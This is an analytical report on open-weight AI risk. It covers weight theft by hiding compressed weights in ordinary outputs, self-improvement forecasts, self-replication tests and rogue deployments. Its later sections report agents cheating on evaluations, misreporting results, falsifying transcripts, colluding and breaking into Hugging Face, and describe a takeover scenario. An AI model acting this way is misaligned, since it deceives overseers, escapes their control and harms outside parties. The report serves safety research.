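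Later researchers have tried to filter more precisely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, because a useful document may contain only a few dangerous words. According to *DETER* (2026), this preserves more harmless knowledge and works better in larger models. *DETER* tests a different method, which periodically uses the dangerous text during training to make that subject harder for the model to learn later. Developers have been slower to adopt such methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out sexual content and personal data, but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

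### Making a trained model resist tampering

Developers can also try to protect a model that has already learned dangerous material. "Unlearning" methods train the model to lose its knowledge of a subject, and tamper-resistant training prepares it to resist attempts to restore that knowledge, sometimes by simulating them. Researchers who design these defences often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues found that even the best last for only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks. But defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

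*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, explains why these methods do worse than filtering. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge without removing it, and in one case further training on ten unrelated examples brought it back.

Few developers test how well their models resist tampering. When Casper's team reviewed the field, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. The framework now calls this test necessary, since a model's good behavior at release may be a poor guide to what others can modify it to do.

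### Releasing a model gradually or in part

Thinking Machines, a developer of open models, commits in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* to releasing models in stages and supporting defenders. Each stage lets the company find problems while it can still stop the release, but this protection ends once it publishes the weights.

A developer could keep more control over a model by publishing most of its layers and running the rest on its own servers, so that nobody could use the model without the developer's cooperation. This slows the model down, because data has to travel back and forth for every token. Attackers can also easily reconstruct a small missing part, and researchers do not yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold. Encryption might allow people to hold a model they cannot run on their own, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of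 weights, and Kimi K2 has about a trillion.

Researchers have also begun to train models with certain capabilities in separate modules. A developer could then publish the model without, say, its virology module. This would preserve most of the benefits of an open release, including private use, but researchers have demonstrated the method only at small scale.

### When somebody steals the weights

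Theft of a model's weights may be more dangerous than a planned release, because a company that relies on classifiers and customer bans has less reason to make the weights themselves resistant to tampering.

An ordinary one-gigabit connection could carry the terabyte or so of a top open model's weights in a little over two hours, so companies can make theft harder by limiting how much data leaves their servers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, calculated how long a theft would take under such a limit. They imagine a thief who has broken into the server but has to hide pieces of the file in the model's ordinary answers to accounts the thief controls:

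days needed = (file size ÷ compression) ÷ (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share of that data the thief can use)

For a model of about 3.6 terabytes, they assume 200,000 accounts, a usable share of one tenth and a 0.1% chance of detection each day. Those assumptions give these results:

| What the service sends to users | Compression | Time needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
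|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 16 years | 0.2% |
| Text | 32-fold | 6 months | 83% |
| Text and images | None | 4 months | 89% |
| Text and images | 32-fold | 4 days | Over 99% |

The detection rate is a guess, and moving more data would probably raise it. But compression helps the thief even if the company is much more alert. If the daily chance of detection were 5%, a theft lasting four months would almost certainly fail, while one lasting four days would succeed about 83% of the time.

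Ordinary compression has to leave a model fast enough to use, but a thief can shrink the file much further and repair the damage afterwards with extra training. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16-fold and repaired it with about 0.01% as much text as its original training used. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. Compression of nearly 30-fold lowered the score to 48.4%. A larger model lost more, though they gave it much less repair training. They based their highest estimate, 100-fold or more, on how closely a bigger model's compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully test what that model could still do. The 32-fold rows in the table are therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

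Brown and colleagues tried several defences on the weights themselves and prefer a hidden mark that records where and when a copy was made. A company can add the mark in a tenth of a second. It survived ordinary further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. The mark would help investigators trace a leak but would not let the company recall the copy.

Public evidence about security at the leading developers is mostly indirect. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models, like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, escaped internal tests and hacked companies. Escaping a test environment is different from stealing weights, but the escapes show that two of the best-funded developers misjudged how well they had isolated their own systems. Even perfect security for the weights would not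 stop rivals from distilling a model by training their own on its answers.

### Proving that no copy remains

Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips, spreads each working copy over 1,000 of them and saves the weights once a day for 90 days. By the end it has 100 copies in the cluster and 90 saved versions, not counting backups. Deleting the final version would not get rid of the model, because the version saved a day earlier is nearly the same.

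Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". An inspector can confirm that a particular disk is blank, but confirming that a model is gone would require knowing about every disk that ever held it, including any that an employee took home. Tamper-proof records of the training run would help, but Barnett notes that somebody might still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips, such as their power use. The developer, which inspectors most need to check, would find this easiest. Cryptographic methods can show that a company trained a model in a certain way, but not that it made no other copy.

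How much proof of deletion matters depends on the danger. A company that really deletes an unreleased model removes the risk that terrorists will use it, even if nobody believes the company. A treaty between rivals requires proof, because a government that suspects the other side of keeping a copy will want one too. Barnett's claim that training a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse is therefore much stronger for treaties than for terrorism.

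Releases differ in the same way:

| Who has access | Whether anyone can reverse it |
|---|---|
| Customers, through the developer's service | Yes, though they keep any answers they saved |
| Users who hold part of the model | Yes, unless somebody reconstructs the rest |
| A few named organisations that hold the weights | Perhaps, at a high cost and without proof |
| One group that stole the weights | Perhaps, if the authorities catch it early, but without proof |
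| Anyone who wants to download the weights | No |

Websites can still remove a published model, and hosting companies can refuse to run it, but neither step stops people who already have the file and a server from running it themselves.

### When an old model stops being dangerous

The copies are permanent, but how dangerous they are depends on how much harm society can absorb. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* applies this test to releases. If software companies fix every flaw a model can find, its attacks stop working against anyone who has installed the updates. But the model remains as dangerous to a water plant that cannot update its software as it was on the day of its release.

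An old model can also become more dangerous, as Z.ai showed when it built GLM-5.3 on GLM-5.2's base model. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but new training methods and better tools will reach some of them, so defenders have to prepare for the strongest version somebody could make from the old weights.

Once a better open model is available, most attackers will use it, so the old model adds little extra risk, even though the total danger may have grown. According to the framework, each release in a series can look acceptable while their risks add up.

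Researchers could check whether an old model has become harmless for hacking by modifying it as an attacker would and running it against copies of poorly protected networks. For biology, they could run only partial checks, such as testing whether DNA companies catch suspicious orders. Nobody can safely run a full trial of society's defences against an engineered virus, so it would be much harder to know when a model that can help design one was no longer a threat.

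## How close AI systems are to improving themselves

A published model's weights never change, but people keep finding ways to get more out of old models and to train better ones for less. AI systems now do a growing share of that research. Proponents of the closing-window argument expect them to eventually do all of it. AI development would then no longer depend on human researchers, one of its few remaining chokepoints.

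### Assistants, researchers and successors

People use "self-improvement" for very different amounts of automation. At the low end, AI speeds up human researchers much as a faster computer would. Further along, it does most of the research while people choose the questions and judge the answers. In full recursive self-improvement, it designs and trains its own successor without human direction. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) uses "self-improving AI" only for systems with no human in the loop. It argues that people and AI systems should do the research together because that would be faster and safer.

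A government has more ways to intervene while people still direct the research. It can question a research director, protect a whistleblower or order a company to drop a project. Once people no longer direct the research, the government can do little except control chips and electricity.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a target of March 2028 for a full automated researcher and says people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The intern is unreliable. Two months after the announcement, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents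 finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

AI systems have already helped make other AI systems. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped post-train another model, Luna, working from instructions that The Decoder describes as fairly underspecified. OpenAI says this saved researchers several weeks. But full self-improvement would require a system to produce something better than itself, and Luna was smaller than Sol and was trained with methods that people had already developed.

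### The feedback model

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. A simple model represents this with a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work developers get from the same hardware.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and r is 2. One doubling of efficiency then needs total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. The doubling therefore takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, times as long as the last one. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, the work again goes twice as fast, and the doubling takes twice as long.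 In general:

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 26 months |
| 1 | As long as the last | 5 years |
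| 0.75 | 1.26 times as long | 17 years |
| 0.5 | Twice as long | About 500 years |

If r stays above 1, progress accelerates until it reaches a constraint the model leaves out, such as a physical limit on efficiency. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

Nobody can observe r directly, and plausible inputs put it on either side of 1. One way to estimate it is to divide the number of times efficiency doubles in a year by the number of times cumulative research effort does. Carlsmith uses a rate at which the necessary computation halves every eight months, so efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. At that rate, r is 1.5 if research effort doubles every year and 0.75 if it quadruples. Research effort is hard to measure because it combines people, whose numbers grow fairly slowly, with computation for experiments, which has grown much faster. How an analyst combines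 them can therefore determine whether the model predicts an explosion. r may also fall as researchers use up the easier ideas.

The main objection to the model is that research needs experiments, which need chips. A million AI researchers sharing one cluster would spend most of their time waiting for it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a common economic formula in which labour and computation for experiments are about equally important. If computation is fixed, doubling the labour multiplies research output by only 1.41. For r = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the research goes 1.41 times as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. On this assumption, r has to be above 2 for progress to accelerate.

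People who expect an intelligence explosion can answer that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same cluster can run more experiments. This is probably true of small experiments. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and checking whether it does takes a large experiment.

The model also assumes that AI does all the research work. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, research as a whole speeds up only about five times. Even if the 90% took no time, the speedup would be only tenfold. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

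### Anthropic's evidence from June 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains some of the most detailed evidence any developer has published about automating its own work. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure, a count of lines, measures quantity and almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes almost no effort to produce, engineers ask for a lot that nobody would have bothered to write before. Writing code is also only part of AI research. Epoch AI has divided the research done at a frontier company into more than sixty kinds of task, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

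Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so this result is not a reason to expect a 52-fold speedup in real training. The comparison between models is more informative because it shows a very large improvement within a year, though on a task where a computer can check every attempt.

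In one experiment, a team of Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers, then scored new methods by how much of that gap they recovered. The two people recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. That is about ten times as many hours as the two people worked, assuming a normal 40-hour week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

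Anthropic tested research judgement separately. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether Claude's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It chose Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it chose the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

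Combining the two figures gives a less impressive result than the first alone. If researchers are off course at one moment in five, Claude's suggestion would be better about 29% of the time overall. It would be better more than half the time only if researchers were off course at more than two thirds of such moments. The calculation is rough because neither set of moments was a random sample, but it suggests that in early 2026 a researcher was better off asking Claude for a second opinion than letting it run the project.

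### A doubled pace of progress

Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This is stronger evidence of an overall speedup in AI progress than faster code and good test scores, which do not prove one.

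The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

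Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers disclose that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates that if the study's result is right, researchers must be getting enough help to work about ten times as fast. A model's capability depends on the computation used to train it and the quality of the methods, and the calculation assumes that each used to contribute half of the yearly progress. To double the total while computation grows at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, researchers then have to work nine (three squared) times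 as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas also become harder to find.

Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Anthropic warns that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. OpenAI's figure is lower. Its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). A day of an agent's work may also be worth less than a day of a person's.

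A doubled pace could be a single step up rather than the start of an explosion. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But one year of noisy scores can hardly show whether the pace is still rising. METR also reports that AI working without human help cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

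Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company has crossed it. In its stock market filing that month, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

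### Research without a score to chase

AI agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional money for chips, and internet access. The researchers who wrote those two papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

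The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like the human authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent. Other AI systems that reviewed the drafts found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

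The sample is very small. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner, who have all taken positions in the wider dispute, helped write the study. Still, when a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted one of the questions, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a method when they had a score to improve (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Its researchers chose a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the technique, 3,000 chip-hours each to find something as good. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after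 allowing for the extra time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the repeats out of its write-up. A company that relied on such agents would have to check every result, and the time its staff spent checking would offset part of the gain.

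Newer models did better, but the improvement is not very informative. GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, had probably been trained on the original paper and rebuilt part of the method from memory. It still did not match the human result, so carrying out an idea was difficult even for a model that already had one.

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected roughly this pattern, and thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that AI systems that could solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research, and METR's findings suggest that they were right.

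The results from Anthropic and from the outside tests are compatible. Agents can try thousands of variations and often beat skilled researchers when people choose the problem and a computer can score every attempt, but they fail when they have to judge whether a question is worth asking or a result means anything. Anthropic argues that this gap may matter little, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The doubled pace METR reported supports that argument, since Anthropic sped up while people were still choosing the direction. By late 2026 the leading companies had gone well beyond using AI as a simple assistant, but they had not reached full self-improvement.

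### Progress that training limits do not reach

Barnett warns that when AI systems find better methods just by running, inspectors have no training run to detect. After ten doublings of efficiency, a model that once needed a thousand times the legal limit on compute would fit within that limit. If r is 1.5 and AI does all the research, those ten doublings would take a little over two years.

How realistic this is depends on the hardware, and the public tests of automated research use very little of it. A cluster of 16 chips, the largest that Barnett and his co-authors would leave outside monitored data centres, could supply Epoch AI's 3,000 chip-hours in less than eight days. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each run used eight chips for up to eight days.

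No test on this scale has produced a method known to improve a frontier model. Prime Intellect is not sure that the methods from its exercise would work at larger scale, and Anthropic's 97% result did not transfer cleanly. Researchers have to test a promising idea on a large model before relying on it, so a limit on large training runs would also slow the research, unless small experiments become much better at predicting what works on large models.

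| Route | Models it needs | Hardware it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A small team uses AI to speed up its research | Models on sale now, or the best open ones | One server to run an open model, plus chips for the team's experiments |
| A group improves a published model with further training | The published model and an AI assistant | A few chips for a small model, a cluster for the largest |
| AI does most of the research for a new frontier model | The best closed models, possibly unreleased ones | Many copies running at once, a cluster for experiments and a large final training run |
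| Full recursive self-improvement | None that exists yet | At least as much to begin with, possibly far less once methods improve |

The first two routes are already open to many people. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though this is probably too high, as Anthropic acknowledges. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, matched the later Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. If Kimi is nearly as good at research engineering, much of the help that Anthropic's researchers had in the spring is now permanently available to anyone with a server.

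Models that double a leading company's pace of progress nearly meet Barnett's broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model, and open models are not far behind them. No model yet meets his narrower definition, which covers models that automate research enough to produce a directly dangerous successor. The tests by Kirgis and Epoch AI are early attempts to measure how close models are to that point.

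The other two routes still need the kind of cluster that inspectors can find. Anthropic expects that the pace of full self-improvement would depend entirely on the available computation and how quickly the systems found more efficient methods. Control over large clusters would then remain useful even after human researchers were no longer needed, though each gain in efficiency would make it less useful.

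### Whether the leaders pull away

Self-improvement could also slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. If the company with the best AI researchers improves fastest, its rivals and open models may fall further behind, though this depends on whether they speed up too.

Suppose closed and open models improve at the same steady pace, with open models four months behind, and AI then speeds up some of their developers.

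| Who speeds up | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 months | 4 months |
| The leader doubles its pace, and open developers do not change theirs | 8 months | 14 months |
| The leader doubles its pace, and open developers go 40% faster | 6 months | 9 months |
| Both double their pace | 2 months | 2 months |

If only the leading developer speeds up, it reaches each capability earlier, while open models reach it when they would have anyway. This lengthens Toner's adaptation buffer and gives defenders more warning, if the leader tells them what it has. If everyone speeds up, the frontier advances just as fast, but the buffer shrinks because each capability reaches the public sooner and with half the notice.

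Leaders keep several advantages even after a model is published. They have more chips, both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computation as members of the public do. Leaders can also keep their best models private, which gives them better research assistants than anyone else has and prevents rivals from distilling those models.

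Followers have advantages too. They can buy access to very good closed models for their own research and hire people who know how the leaders work. A new training method may fill only a few pages, so it is much easier to leak than a terabyte of weights. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's report, which suggests that the company thinks such knowledge would help its rivals.

So far the leading developers do not seem to have pulled away. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from October 2025, yet AISI's estimates of how far open models lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and July 2026 and have broadly held since. This is consistent with open developers speeding up too, whether through their own research or distillation.

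However, these comparisons cover only public models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at those could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. If the leading companies are extending their lead, the gap will show first in models they have not released.

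## How autonomous AI systems are, and whether a spreading one could be stopped

The AI systems that speed up research at OpenAI and Anthropic run on chips those companies control, so the companies can switch them off. Proponents of the closing-window argument expect people to lose this power once a system can copy itself and keep running without human help. Such a system would have to complete long tasks alone and have particular skills, such as earning money and paying for a server, and researchers have tested AI systems for both.

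### Measuring autonomy by the length of a task

METR measures the ability to complete long tasks with what it calls a time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its researchers first pay skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and take an average of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Agents usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so the researchers fit a curve to the results. In simplified form it is:

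chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model has a horizon of 8 hours and *b* is 1, it should complete 80% of its attempts at 2-hour tasks and 20% at 32-hour tasks.

An 8-hour horizon describes how difficult a task a model can manage, measured by the time a newcomer such as a freelancer would need. Someone who already knows the project would need less time. The horizon does not measure how long the model can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

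A model's chance of success can also be far from even on individual tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can score them. Few jobs are like that. METR found that agents do substantially worse when scored on the whole result, and it expects horizons on other valuable work to vary enormously.

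However, the horizon has grown quickly, from about three and a half minutes for the first version of GPT-4 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the horizon of the leading models has doubled every 196 days since 2019 (about 4-fold growth a year), every 131 days since 2023 (about 7-fold) and every 89 days since 2024 (about 17-fold). The fastest rate is the least certain, because it covers the shortest period and depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time for the same period was 109 days, or about 10-fold growth a year.

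The measurement has since become less reliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and uses estimates for the rest. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, it also fails too few for METR to tell at what task length its success rate would drop to 50%. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

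Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

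| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its usual rule makes sense for judging how well a model does honest work. But breaking out of a test also takes skill, and that skill matters more for judging whether a system could escape. The lowest figure may therefore understate the relevant ability.

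The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a better guide to work outside software tests. Agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of results at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

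Agents still fail most of these projects, but a system trying to support itself could choose the kinds of work it does well and take many jobs at once. A score of 41.3% suggests that the best models could earn some money honestly if they could find clients and receive payment.

### Testing the parts of self-replication

The UK's AI Security Institute tests the parts of replication separately, to avoid releasing a model onto the internet. Its RepliBench has 20 evaluations, and the 11 it uses to compare models over time cover four steps: obtaining a copy of the system's own weights, obtaining computing power, installing itself there and staying there. Tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying time on a cloud company's computers.

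The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on those 11 evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The institute had not seen any model try to copy itself without being told to.

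A system that scores 60% on the parts of replication can have a much lower chance of replicating. If it has to complete four steps in a row, with a 60% chance at each, it completes all four only 13% of the time. If its chances are uneven, say 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, the average is still 60% but it completes all four only 9% of the time.

If a model can try each step five times, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing the sequence rises from 13% to 96% in the even case and from 9% to 77% in the uneven one. But a model that lacks a skill tends to fail the same way every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of the tasks near its horizon. A failed attempt might also alert a bank or hosting company, which could then block the next one. The UK AI Security Institute notes that its tasks are simplified, and that a real system would have to complete them in sequence without being detected.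 It thought 2025 models were unlikely to manage this.

A few months later, METR looked at a different route, in which a system could stay inside the company that made it and secretly use that company's chips. METR calls this a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning.

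METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the participating companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very hard to remove. METR expected that protection to weaken considerably in the coming months. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it, so the report could not hold them to account as a government inspection might.

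### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent received a piece of software and a description of a flaw in it, and was meant to work alone to exploit that flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

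The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they ran their own commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

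The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues that would help them fool the test's scoring program. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, so they did not need to steal them. But they had concluded from a published paper about the test that the program would also check how they got each answer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

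Agents often helped one another to their own disadvantage. Some ran experiments because the results would be useful to the others, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own task. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. A few refused, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

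Some agents also falsified records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The examples were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scoring program rather than people. But a human investigator would read the same transcripts, and METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can get past controls meant to isolate them and can keep a project going for longer than any single agent runs. It is much weaker evidence that they can replicate. The agents ran programs on other companies' machines, but the models kept running on computers that OpenAI could switch off. When a large share of the runs ended around the start of 12 July, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The agents were trying to get a better score rather than to survive,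 and OpenAI does not report that any of them copied its own weights.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents sooner. One of its teams had noticed messages between agents in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what the messages meant. OpenAI has monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It says that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Instead, the company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access. By then, agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

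A few weeks earlier, METR had found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and clumsy concealment, it would probably catch something worse. That reasoning applies only where the monitors are running. METR had also warned that a model that misbehaved less might have learned to avoid detection.

OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. But someone running an open-weight or stolen model can leave out that setup.

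METR's investigators spent only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. Their investigation covered events only up to 13 July and did not include the later break-in at OpenAI's own cluster.

Cotra, one of the investigators, took a much more alarming view in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that the incident seemed to her more than halfway from the simpler cheating of six months earlier to a complete AI takeover. She thinks that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting deployment inside an AI company. They might then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit each new model it trained. As the company handed over more of its work, the agents could gain control of it, and eventually of the governments and armed forces that relied on its systems.

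"More than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and each later step in her scenario would require agents to do more than they did in July. Those agents hardly tried to hide from people, and their cooperation sometimes turned into conflict. But no model has to escape in her scenario, because the company doesn't know what its systems are doing and so keeps supplying them with chips and electricity. Its staff could still switch the system off if they realised they should.

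### What a system would need outside

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR, considers AI agents that support themselves outside any company's control. It assumes the model weights have already left the developer's control through publication or theft, so the agents don't have to escape. A person could start them deliberately. They would then need money, chips and a way to stay hidden.

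A spreading AI system would cost little to run at first. The largest open models fit on a server with eight chips. At $3 per chip-hour, renting the server costs about $580 a day, or $210,000 a year. It can run several agents at once. The agents might pay for it with freelance work, but fraud or extortion would probably earn more. A thousand servers would cost about $210 million a year, which only a very successful criminal operation could afford.

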